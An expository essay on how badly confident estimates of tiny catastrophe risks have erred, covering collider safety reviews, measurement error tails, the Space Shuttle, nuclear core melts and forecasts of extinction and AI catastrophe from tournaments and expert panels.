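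Jaffe and colleagues also calculated bounds from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. Their bounds on the chance of disaster from running RHIC for ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to about 1 in 100,000, depending on how strangelets form. Kent reports that their first version described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and that they withdrew such remarks after his criticism. He suspects that they confused ruling out a high chance of disaster with ruling out a small one. The Moon's survival practically rules out a high chance, but a chance of 1 in 10,000 would not be surprising. In 2015 Kent corrected an error in his own paper that had doubled one of these bounds.

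The official review also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10^47 comparable natural collisions have occurred close enough to have affected us, compared with the 2 × 10^11 planned at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues therefore put the chance of RHIC causing this at no more than 2 × 10^(−36).

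Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in this kind of reasoning after RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can exist only where no such disaster has yet happened, however common disasters are, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is at least a thousand times smaller, or below 10^(−12) a year. Over ten years of running, this bound is almost 25 orders of magnitude higher than 2 × 10^(−36). The true risk may still be zero, but the old argument could not justify a figure that low.

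The correction had flaws too. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, showed that the Earth's age is no evidence about the risk of disasters that can destroy a planet only after it has formed, such as a strangelet. Kent added that, on the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues, accelerators might be only ten times less risky than natural events, rather than a thousand. The bound would then be 10^(−10) a year, even if the rest of the argument held. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They bound the risk from strangelets and black holes mainly by the survival of other planets and old stars, and still use the Earth's age to bound the risk from the decay of empty space, which would also prevent later planets from forming.

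### Layers of argument at the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute concerned black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was building. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN report answered that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether it would.

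Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, responded with a series of arguments, each needed only if the previous one fails. They first defended the view that microscopic black holes decay almost instantly. Even if they were stable, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years. Most would carry an electric charge, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without doing visible harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, although both processes rest on the same quantum principles.

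The last layer covers the case where black holes are both stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If they affect it at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remnants of dead stars) that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano chose the worst case wherever they were uncertain. The official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied on this work and concluded that such black holes "present no conceivable danger".

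Ord and colleagues praise this structure because the whole argument fails only if every layer fails. If each of three layers had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But if each later layer had a 50% chance of being flawed when the earlier ones were, the chance would be 1 in 400. The layers rely on some of the same physics, and four of the five people who wrote the official assessment worked at CERN. Johnson reports that one of them, John Ellis, later called such safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

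Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster happens, would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster under a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it unwise to assume this without a further argument. This is the weakest point in their case, because the most likely flaws would leave the Earth unharmed. A disaster would also require extra dimensions of the right size, a black hole that neither decays nor keeps its charge, and some reason why white dwarfs survive. A physicist could reasonably put the figure well below 0.15%.

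Kent derives a much stricter threshold from British rules on nuclear waste, which seek to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard allows a yearly extinction risk of only about 10^(−15). If the chance of a flawed argument is 1 in 10,000, P(X | ¬A) would have to be below 10^(−11) to meet this threshold, which nobody could justify by judgement alone. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests only if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. According to Kent, the report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contained no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

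Johnson found no published probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano mentioned figures below 10^(−40) in a talk. Those figures were for the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics made such black holes dangerous. Using error rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 from published papers, Johnson concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is wrong. Johnson adds that a flawed assessment would remove the reason for trusting so small a number, but would not make the collider dangerous.

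### The analyst who misses the main route

Flawed arguments become more dangerous when the most optimistic of several analysts decides. Suppose that ten laboratories assess the release of a gene drive whose true risk of catastrophe is 1%. Almost all of the risk comes from one route, say the spread of the altered gene to a second species, and the other routes together contribute only 0.001%. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of missing the main route. The chance that at least one of them misses it is

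1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

That laboratory's estimate will be about a thousand times too low. If no laboratory misses the route and the other errors have a spread of 0.42, as in the reactor study, the lowest of ten estimates is typically only 4.3 times too low. So if any laboratory has missed the route, the lowest estimate almost certainly comes from one that did. The table gives the chance that at least one estimate falls below the action threshold of 0.1%.

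| Number of laboratories | At least one misses the main route | Wrong release if nobody could miss it | Wrong release if each has a 10% chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.6% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 8.9% | 68% |
| 20 | 88% | 17% | 90% |

Nine out of ten estimates in this example are good, so the group would look reliable to anyone who checked a typical one. Most of the errors are small, but a cluster of them are enormous understatements.

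If all ten laboratories copied the list of routes from the same source, either all of them would miss the route or none would, and the chance of a wrong release would fall from 68% to about 18%. Working independently makes it more likely that at least one laboratory misses the route, but also that another notices it. That laboratory can prevent the error only if they all compare lists before any of them acts.

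The formula can protect a laboratory that has missed the route. Suppose the laboratory reports a 0.001% chance of catastrophe but allows a 10% chance that it has overlooked something important, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 2%. Its overall estimate becomes 0.2%, which is above the threshold, so it does not proceed. Setting a minimum for every reported probability would have a similar effect.

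### Objections

If no argument can reduce a risk to zero, taking tiny risks of catastrophe seriously might seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* gives the example of a jar of tomato sauce, which anyone who took every such risk seriously would have to do without. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The risks do not cancel this way for colliders, because critics had described a specific mechanism that could operate only if the machine ran. Johnson makes a similar distinction about a physicist's joke that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Quantum mechanics gives almost any event some such chance, so the joke does not address the argument about black holes.

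*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It considers the same objection and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. The formula supports this reply, since a possible flaw in the argument barely changes an estimate of 10%.

The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Sandberg estimates in his post that only about 1% of speculative papers in theoretical physics are right. A paper concluding that an accelerator would certainly destroy the Earth should therefore raise a reader's estimate of that risk to about 1%, which justifies a closer look but not panic.

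Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, a reported probability of one in a billion would still become 0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6), or about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

Lotteries are a harder case because people make mistakes in far more than one calculation in 100 million, yet nobody should conclude that a ticket has a much better chance than the printed odds. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong post, answers that when a calculation fails, people should return to what they believed before it. They know before calculating that tickets almost never win, so P(X | ¬A) is tiny. A new physics experiment has no comparable record, although theory gives some guidance.

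The philosopher Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects appeals to unspecified dangers as a fallacy. Crease separates established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from fictive ones, which people calculate from untested assumptions and should not act on. This is a fair criticism of people who want to close a collider because something unknown might happen. But by the same standard, a bound of 10^(−36) on the probability of a disaster that nobody has observed is also fictive, and cannot show that the machine is safe.

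*Advancing Certainty* objects to using past errors as evidence. It argues that once scientists understand why Kelvin was wrong, they can avoid that mistake, so his failure becomes a weaker reason to doubt today's calculations. On this view, anyone who doubts a calculated probability of 10^(−50) should give a specific reason. The collider reviews only partly support this view. Physicists did find and repair specific flaws, but the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom identified went unrepaired for the first five years of RHIC's operation.

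## How wrong confident estimates have proved

Researchers can eventually check some confident estimates against the truth, or at least against a second estimate of the same quantity. For example, laboratories repeat each other's measurements, and rockets fly often enough for someone to count the failures.

### Measurements that disagree

Scientists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, a range on either side that should contain the true value about 68% of the time. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, tested these ranges on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine, chemistry and toxicology. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements, which Bailey compared in pairs. If two teams report the values x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the normalised difference between them is

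z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is 5 and z, the difference divided by that uncertainty, is 4. Calculating z does not require the true value. If teams had judged their uncertainties correctly and their errors were normal, z would exceed 5 in about 6 of every 10 million pairs of estimates.

| Field | Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Best-fitting ν |
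|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never | infinite |

Disagreements of more than five standard uncertainties were between 35,000 and 210,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicts. Bailey tried many curves, and Student-t distributions fitted by far the best. The last column gives their degrees of freedom.

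Improvements in science have not removed the heavy tails. Measurements made since 2000 disagree about as badly as older ones in most fields, and measurements of seven fundamental constants, including Newton's gravitational constant and the speed of light, have tails as heavy as those of nuclear data. Publication bias cannot explain the tails, because if errors were normal, journals would have to reject millions of studies to produce one false result at five standard uncertainties. The lightest tail, with ν of about 10, came from leading national laboratories that compared physical standards such as mass and length, shared their methods and checked one another regularly. When the same laboratories measured things like the mercury in salmon, ν fell to about 2.

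Some of the causes are known. A German team published a value for Newton's constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and took eight years to find the mistaken assumption about its equipment that had caused the error. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

Bailey suggests why the tails follow a power law. Researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions and seeing whether the results agree. Suppose that an unknown problem makes the true uncertainty t times the reported one. For large t, the chance that N independent results happen to agree anyway falls as t^(−(N−1)). If the chance of a problem larger than t falls as t^(−α) to begin with, the published errors have a power-law tail with

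ν ≈ N − 1 + α

With α = 1, ν is the number of independent checks, so the observed values correspond to two or three checks. Truly independent checks are hard to arrange because they usually all involve the same people, instruments and theories. If this explanation is right, errors in estimates of unprecedented disasters should have tails at least as fat, since those estimates usually get fewer checks than a nuclear half-life does.

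The normalised difference cannot detect an error that both teams share. Physicists' results agree better when they are published close together in time, which Bailey takes as a sign that expectations or common methods influence them. The laboratories in the first row of the table did not know the expected answer or each other's results, and their results had the fattest tails. Agreement in the other fields may therefore overstate their accuracy.

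### Forecasts that met the future

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared an old measurement of each of 340 quantities in nuclear and particle physics with a recent one at least four times as precise, and divided the difference by the old uncertainty. The accepted mass of the electron in 1961, for example, was 3.3 standard uncertainties from its 1990 value. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard uncertainties, where the normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, some 700 times the normal-distribution rate.

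Forecasts did worse. The United Nations had published high, medium and low projections in 1973 for the 1985 populations of 164 countries, and American energy forecasters had published similar ranges for 1990. Shlyakhter treated each range as if the forecasters gave it a 68% chance of containing the outcome. The forecasters may have meant the ranges to be more reliable than that, in which case their overconfidence was greater still. For large errors, the chance of missing by more than x standard deviations was roughly

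e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

where u measures how far people underestimate their own uncertainty. A value of about 1 fits the physical measurements and about 3 fits the population and energy forecasts. By this formula, about 2% of measurements and 16% of forecasts miss by more than five standard deviations. The energy forecasts made in 1987 were closer to the truth than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had narrowed their ranges to match, so they were just as overconfident.

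Shlyakhter's tails are exponential, while Bailey's follow a power law. Much of the difference comes from the choice of data. Shlyakhter dropped every error beyond ten standard deviations to exclude major mistakes, and kept only 114 of the 164 countries. Bailey points out that all the earlier studies that found exponential tails in nuclear and particle physics had left out some measurements, in the largest case the 20% that disagreed most. Even so, the tails in those studies were fatter than exponential beyond about five standard uncertainties. Bailey's curves are the better guide for anyone worried about the most optimistic of several estimates, because major mistakes are what matter there.

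### Odds of a million to one

Bailey and Shlyakhter measured errors in units of the reported uncertainty, which may be tiny, so none of these figures is a log error. The German value for Newton's constant was off by 50 standard uncertainties but was within about 1% of the truth. If an analyst reports a standard deviation of a factor of ten, a risk estimate that is a hundred times too low is off by only two standard deviations. Many estimates of catastrophe probability come with no stated uncertainty, so their errors can't be measured this way.

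The results carry over to log errors only if people who state a range for a small probability are about as overconfident as people who measure or forecast other things. Shlyakhter assumed this when he applied the formula to a calculated risk of cancer from benzene in soil. The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from stated probabilities.

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment in which people chose the likelier answer to general-knowledge questions and then said how sure they were. Answers given at odds of a million to one were right about 90% of the time, or about 96% after careful instruction in what such odds mean. People were therefore wrong about 100,000 times as often as they said, or 40,000 times as often after instruction, which are log errors of −5 and −4.6. Many participants trusted their judgements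 enough to stake money on them.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for professional analysts. A question set with many misleading items makes anyone look overconfident, and people who rarely use extreme odds may say "a million to one" when they mean only that they feel certain. But the second explanation also implies that the number of zeros in a very low estimate may carry little information.

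### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a clear engineering example. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a fatal failure had been. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management's figure had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

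The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management estimated, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. With only two losses, the 90% range for the true average rate is wide, from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21, which would make management's figure between 260 and 4,700 times too low.

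The average hides a change over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous each stage of the programme had been. The risk barely improved during the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had revealed its causes. Over the whole programme it fell by almost a factor of ten. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that this calculation put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. Against that figure, the estimates made before *Challenger* compare as follows:

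| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 83 to 830 |
| Risk assessment of limited scope, 1985 | 1 in 131 | 11 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3 |

The figure of 1 in 12 also comes from a model, and at that risk 24 flights in a row would have succeeded only about 12% of the time. If the 1 in 12 figure is roughly right, every estimate was too low, including the engineers'. The five estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, using the middle of the Wiggins range on a logarithmic scale. Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone. An independent engineer estimated 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and management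 1 in 100,000. These also have a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. A standard deviation between 1 and 2 therefore looks realistic for a group whose members have very different jobs and sources of information.

Feynman wrote that NASA management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", and he did not think this was an honest mistake. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the problem to the Apollo programme, when early risk estimates were disturbingly high and NASA stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. The unilateralist's curse can arise from random errors alone, even among well-meaning people. NASA's situation was worse because the lowest risk estimate came from the people who wanted to launch and had the authority to do so, so its optimism was not due to chance.

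Careful analysts have underestimated risk by much less. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the total early risk of several systems relative to the risk from causes that engineers already understood. The total was about five times the known risk for the Shuttle before *Challenger*, three times for the early American rocket Atlas, and about ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry. The Delta rocket had no gap, because its designers started from the older Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, so the typical gap elsewhere may be smaller.

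These errors are modest, but nearly all are in the same direction, and a bias adds to the effect of picking the lowest estimate. In the gene-drive case, five laboratories with median-unbiased estimates and a spread of 1 wrongly release the gene drive 58% of the time. If their estimates are typically four times too low, this rises to 88%.

### Counting core melts

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics soon attacked the study, and in 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the estimates of overall risk reliable. Some fuel has since melted in several reactors, but people disagree about which accidents to count.

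Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years: three at Fukushima in 2011, two smaller meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl, and Greifswald in East Germany. Benjamin and colleagues count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one accident. The table shows how much the choice of count matters. Its last column gives the chance of at least that many accidents if the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 and accidents were independent.

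| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with the 1975 estimate | Chance at the 1975 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, American reactors only | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 5 times | 17% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times | 4% |
| All of Raju's, with Fukushima as one | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 8 times | 1 in 7,000 |
| All of Raju's, with Fukushima as three | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 10 times | 1 in 700,000 |

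Raju prefers the last count because all three Fukushima reactors add to the total reactor-years. That is the right way to measure the rate, but the last probability in the table is misleading because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The 1975 team also may not have counted smaller accidents as core melts, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in 1969, which melted 50 kg of fuel. The study's estimate was therefore probably too low by a factor of 4 to 10, a log error of −0.6 to −1. The team had claimed that its accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5.

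In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) question the comparison of accident rates with risk estimates. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, site and regulation, and engineers have changed them after each major accident. Published rates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, and the highest comes from counting only reactors with the same types of containment as those at Fukushima. The staff cite estimates for individual American plants of between 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The single American accident is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, so it cannot refute these estimates.

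The accident record is stronger evidence against the much lower rates claimed for newer designs. The French company Areva claimed about 7 core-damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years for its new reactor, Westinghouse claimed 5, and Indian officials claimed 1 for reactors of Russian design. On assumptions that favour the industry, Raju calculates a probability of about 4 × 10^(−24) that the rate for the world's reactors is 1 in 10 million reactor-years or lower. Allowing safety to improve exponentially over time does not reconcile the claims with the record. The calculation shows that experience with existing reactors offers no support for such low rates, but it does not prove the claims wrong, because new designs could be far safer than the reactors that had accidents.

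Part of the underestimate comes from multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent. Raju describes how General Electric in 1966 estimated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that three safety systems would each fail once in a hundred years. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

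Benjamin and colleagues attribute only the Fukushima accident to a danger that analysts had already recognised. At Three Mile Island, inadequate control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis had considered. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 estimate. The 1975 study therefore seems to have been about right for the routes to disaster it included and to have left out others. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report that risk modellers make a similar defence, saying that their critics ignore the limits of what the models cover. Many assessments consider only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant. The defence is fair, but some people have used the resulting number as the risk of the whole plant, which it does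 not measure.

Estimates have been most wrong for the costliest accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that safety analyses underestimate the frequency of nuclear accidents costing more than a billion dollars by about two orders of magnitude. In a record of 174 accidents compiled by Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima accounts for almost 60% of the total cost. Accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer after the 1970s, and the median cost fell by more than two-thirds, but the tail of the cost distribution grew much heavier. For accidents since 1980, the chance of exceeding a given cost is roughly proportional to that cost to the power −0.55, so accidents ten times as expensive are only about 3.5 times rarer. A distribution with a tail this heavy has no finite mean, and an average calculated from the record before 2011 would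 have been far too low.

### Small probabilities that people estimate well

Nuclear engineers have also estimated many small probabilities accurately. Siu and colleagues describe studies that compared the failure rates assumed for pumps, valves and other components with the rates later observed in service for the same types of component, and found them generally consistent. The assumed and observed rates also agreed for four of five types of safety system, and the fifth had too little data for a comparison. In early risk studies, experts' guesses about how often accidents would begin were too high.

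Failure rates for plant components are relatively easy to estimate. Plants have many components similar enough for their records to be pooled, the components fail often enough to count, and analysts update their estimates as the records grow. The Delta rocket had a similar advantage because of experience with Thor. Feynman relied on the same kind of evidence for the Shuttle's solid rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of such rockets, 121 had failed, and he judged from this that a mature rocket might fail 1 time in 50 and that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

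People can deal with small numbers, but errors grow when analysts have to combine many small probabilities into a much smaller one for an event that has never happened, and when nobody can check the result.

### Why very low estimates go uncorrected

If each trial has a chance p of failure, n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

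n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years, to show that the risk of losing a Shuttle was below 1 in 100,000 per flight. When *Challenger* took off, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which could rule out only risks above about 12%. Showing that a new reactor suffers core damage less than 5 times in 10 million reactor-years would take about 6 million reactor-years, almost 400 times the experience of the whole industry up to 2012. An individual plant provides even less evidence. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the estimated frequency is supposed to predict the time until core damage, but no reactor now operating has had core damage.

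A run of successes favours the more optimistic forecaster. Management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk per flight made 24 successful Shuttle flights almost certain, while the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 gave them a probability of 79%. The record before the accident therefore favoured management by odds of about 1.3 to 1. The loss of a Shuttle on the 25th flight changed this to almost 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers. If nobody survives a catastrophe, nobody can correct the estimate afterwards.

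The same difficulty affects the scoring rules that forecasting tournaments use to rate accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast 1,000 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. One always says 1 in 1,000, and the other always says 1 in a million. If exactly one event happens, their total scores are 0.9990 and 0.999998 respectively. The difference of about 0.001 is only about half the penalty for saying 10% instead of 9% on a single question about an event that does not happen.

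The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes the error much more heavily. When an event happens, the first forecaster loses 6.9 points and the second loses 13.8. When it does not happen, the first loses 0.001 and the second almost nothing. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 events will happen, and in that case the second forecaster scores better under either rule despite being wrong by a factor of 1,000.

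Near misses can give an earlier warning. Feynman argued that if the true risk was not so tiny, flights would show problems and near failures long before a disaster, and the Shuttle's flights did. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its solid rockets, although the designers had expected no erosion. On one flight, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

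## How widely estimates of human extinction and AI catastrophe differ

The Space Shuttle's flight record eventually showed whose estimates of its risk had been closer. No such record will settle disagreements about human extinction, but researchers can measure how much the estimates differ.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Bridget Williams and the institute's staff report that it had 169 participants. Eighty were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

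By the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe the medians were 20% and 9%. The medians for AI alone were further apart:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
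| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The ratio between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates is larger for rarer events. The experts' median for extinction is 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100, 37 times by 2050 and 200 times by 2030. The gap in percentage points shrinks instead, to only 0.02 points by 2030. The institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. But the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war before 2100 was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a ratio of 7, almost the same as for AI.

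People within each group disagreed far more than the groups did with each other. On extinction by AI before 2100, the highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. The AI experts gave higher answers that were closer together, and 27 of the 29 who answered gave a probability between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

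People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that optimism depends partly on the person and not just on the problem. If so, the actor with the lowest estimate for one dangerous project is likely to have one of the lowest for the next, which matters for the unilateralist's curse.

### Four months of debate

The institute paid participants for explanations that their teammates found useful and for accurately predicting one another's answers, hoping that the groups would converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

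Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 0.5% before the discussions to 0.38% afterwards, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8, which closes about a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Karger adds that news during the tournament, rather than persuasion, may have lowered the experts' figure.

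Some of the arguments made no progress because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. An expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The format may also have hindered agreement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates.

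The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive version, summarised in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a ratio of 250. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments by the end, but barely converged. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The best of these would be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the groups.

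The two groups agreed that AI was about 90% likely to exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant work by 2100. They also gave similar estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the 250-fold gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about when things might go wrong.

Past accuracy does not identify the better group either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Even a clear difference would have revealed little about which group better estimates extinction risk, since forecasters who predict near-term events well may still be bad at judging tiny probabilities.

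### Surveys and panels since the tournament

The largest sample comes from AI researchers, who were asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyses the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

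The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, on the tournament's 10% definition, if AI progress up to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
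|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The comparison is loose because different people took part and the 2022 question assumed nothing about the speed of progress. It gives no sign that four years of fast progress in AI have raised the experts' median by close to an order of magnitude.

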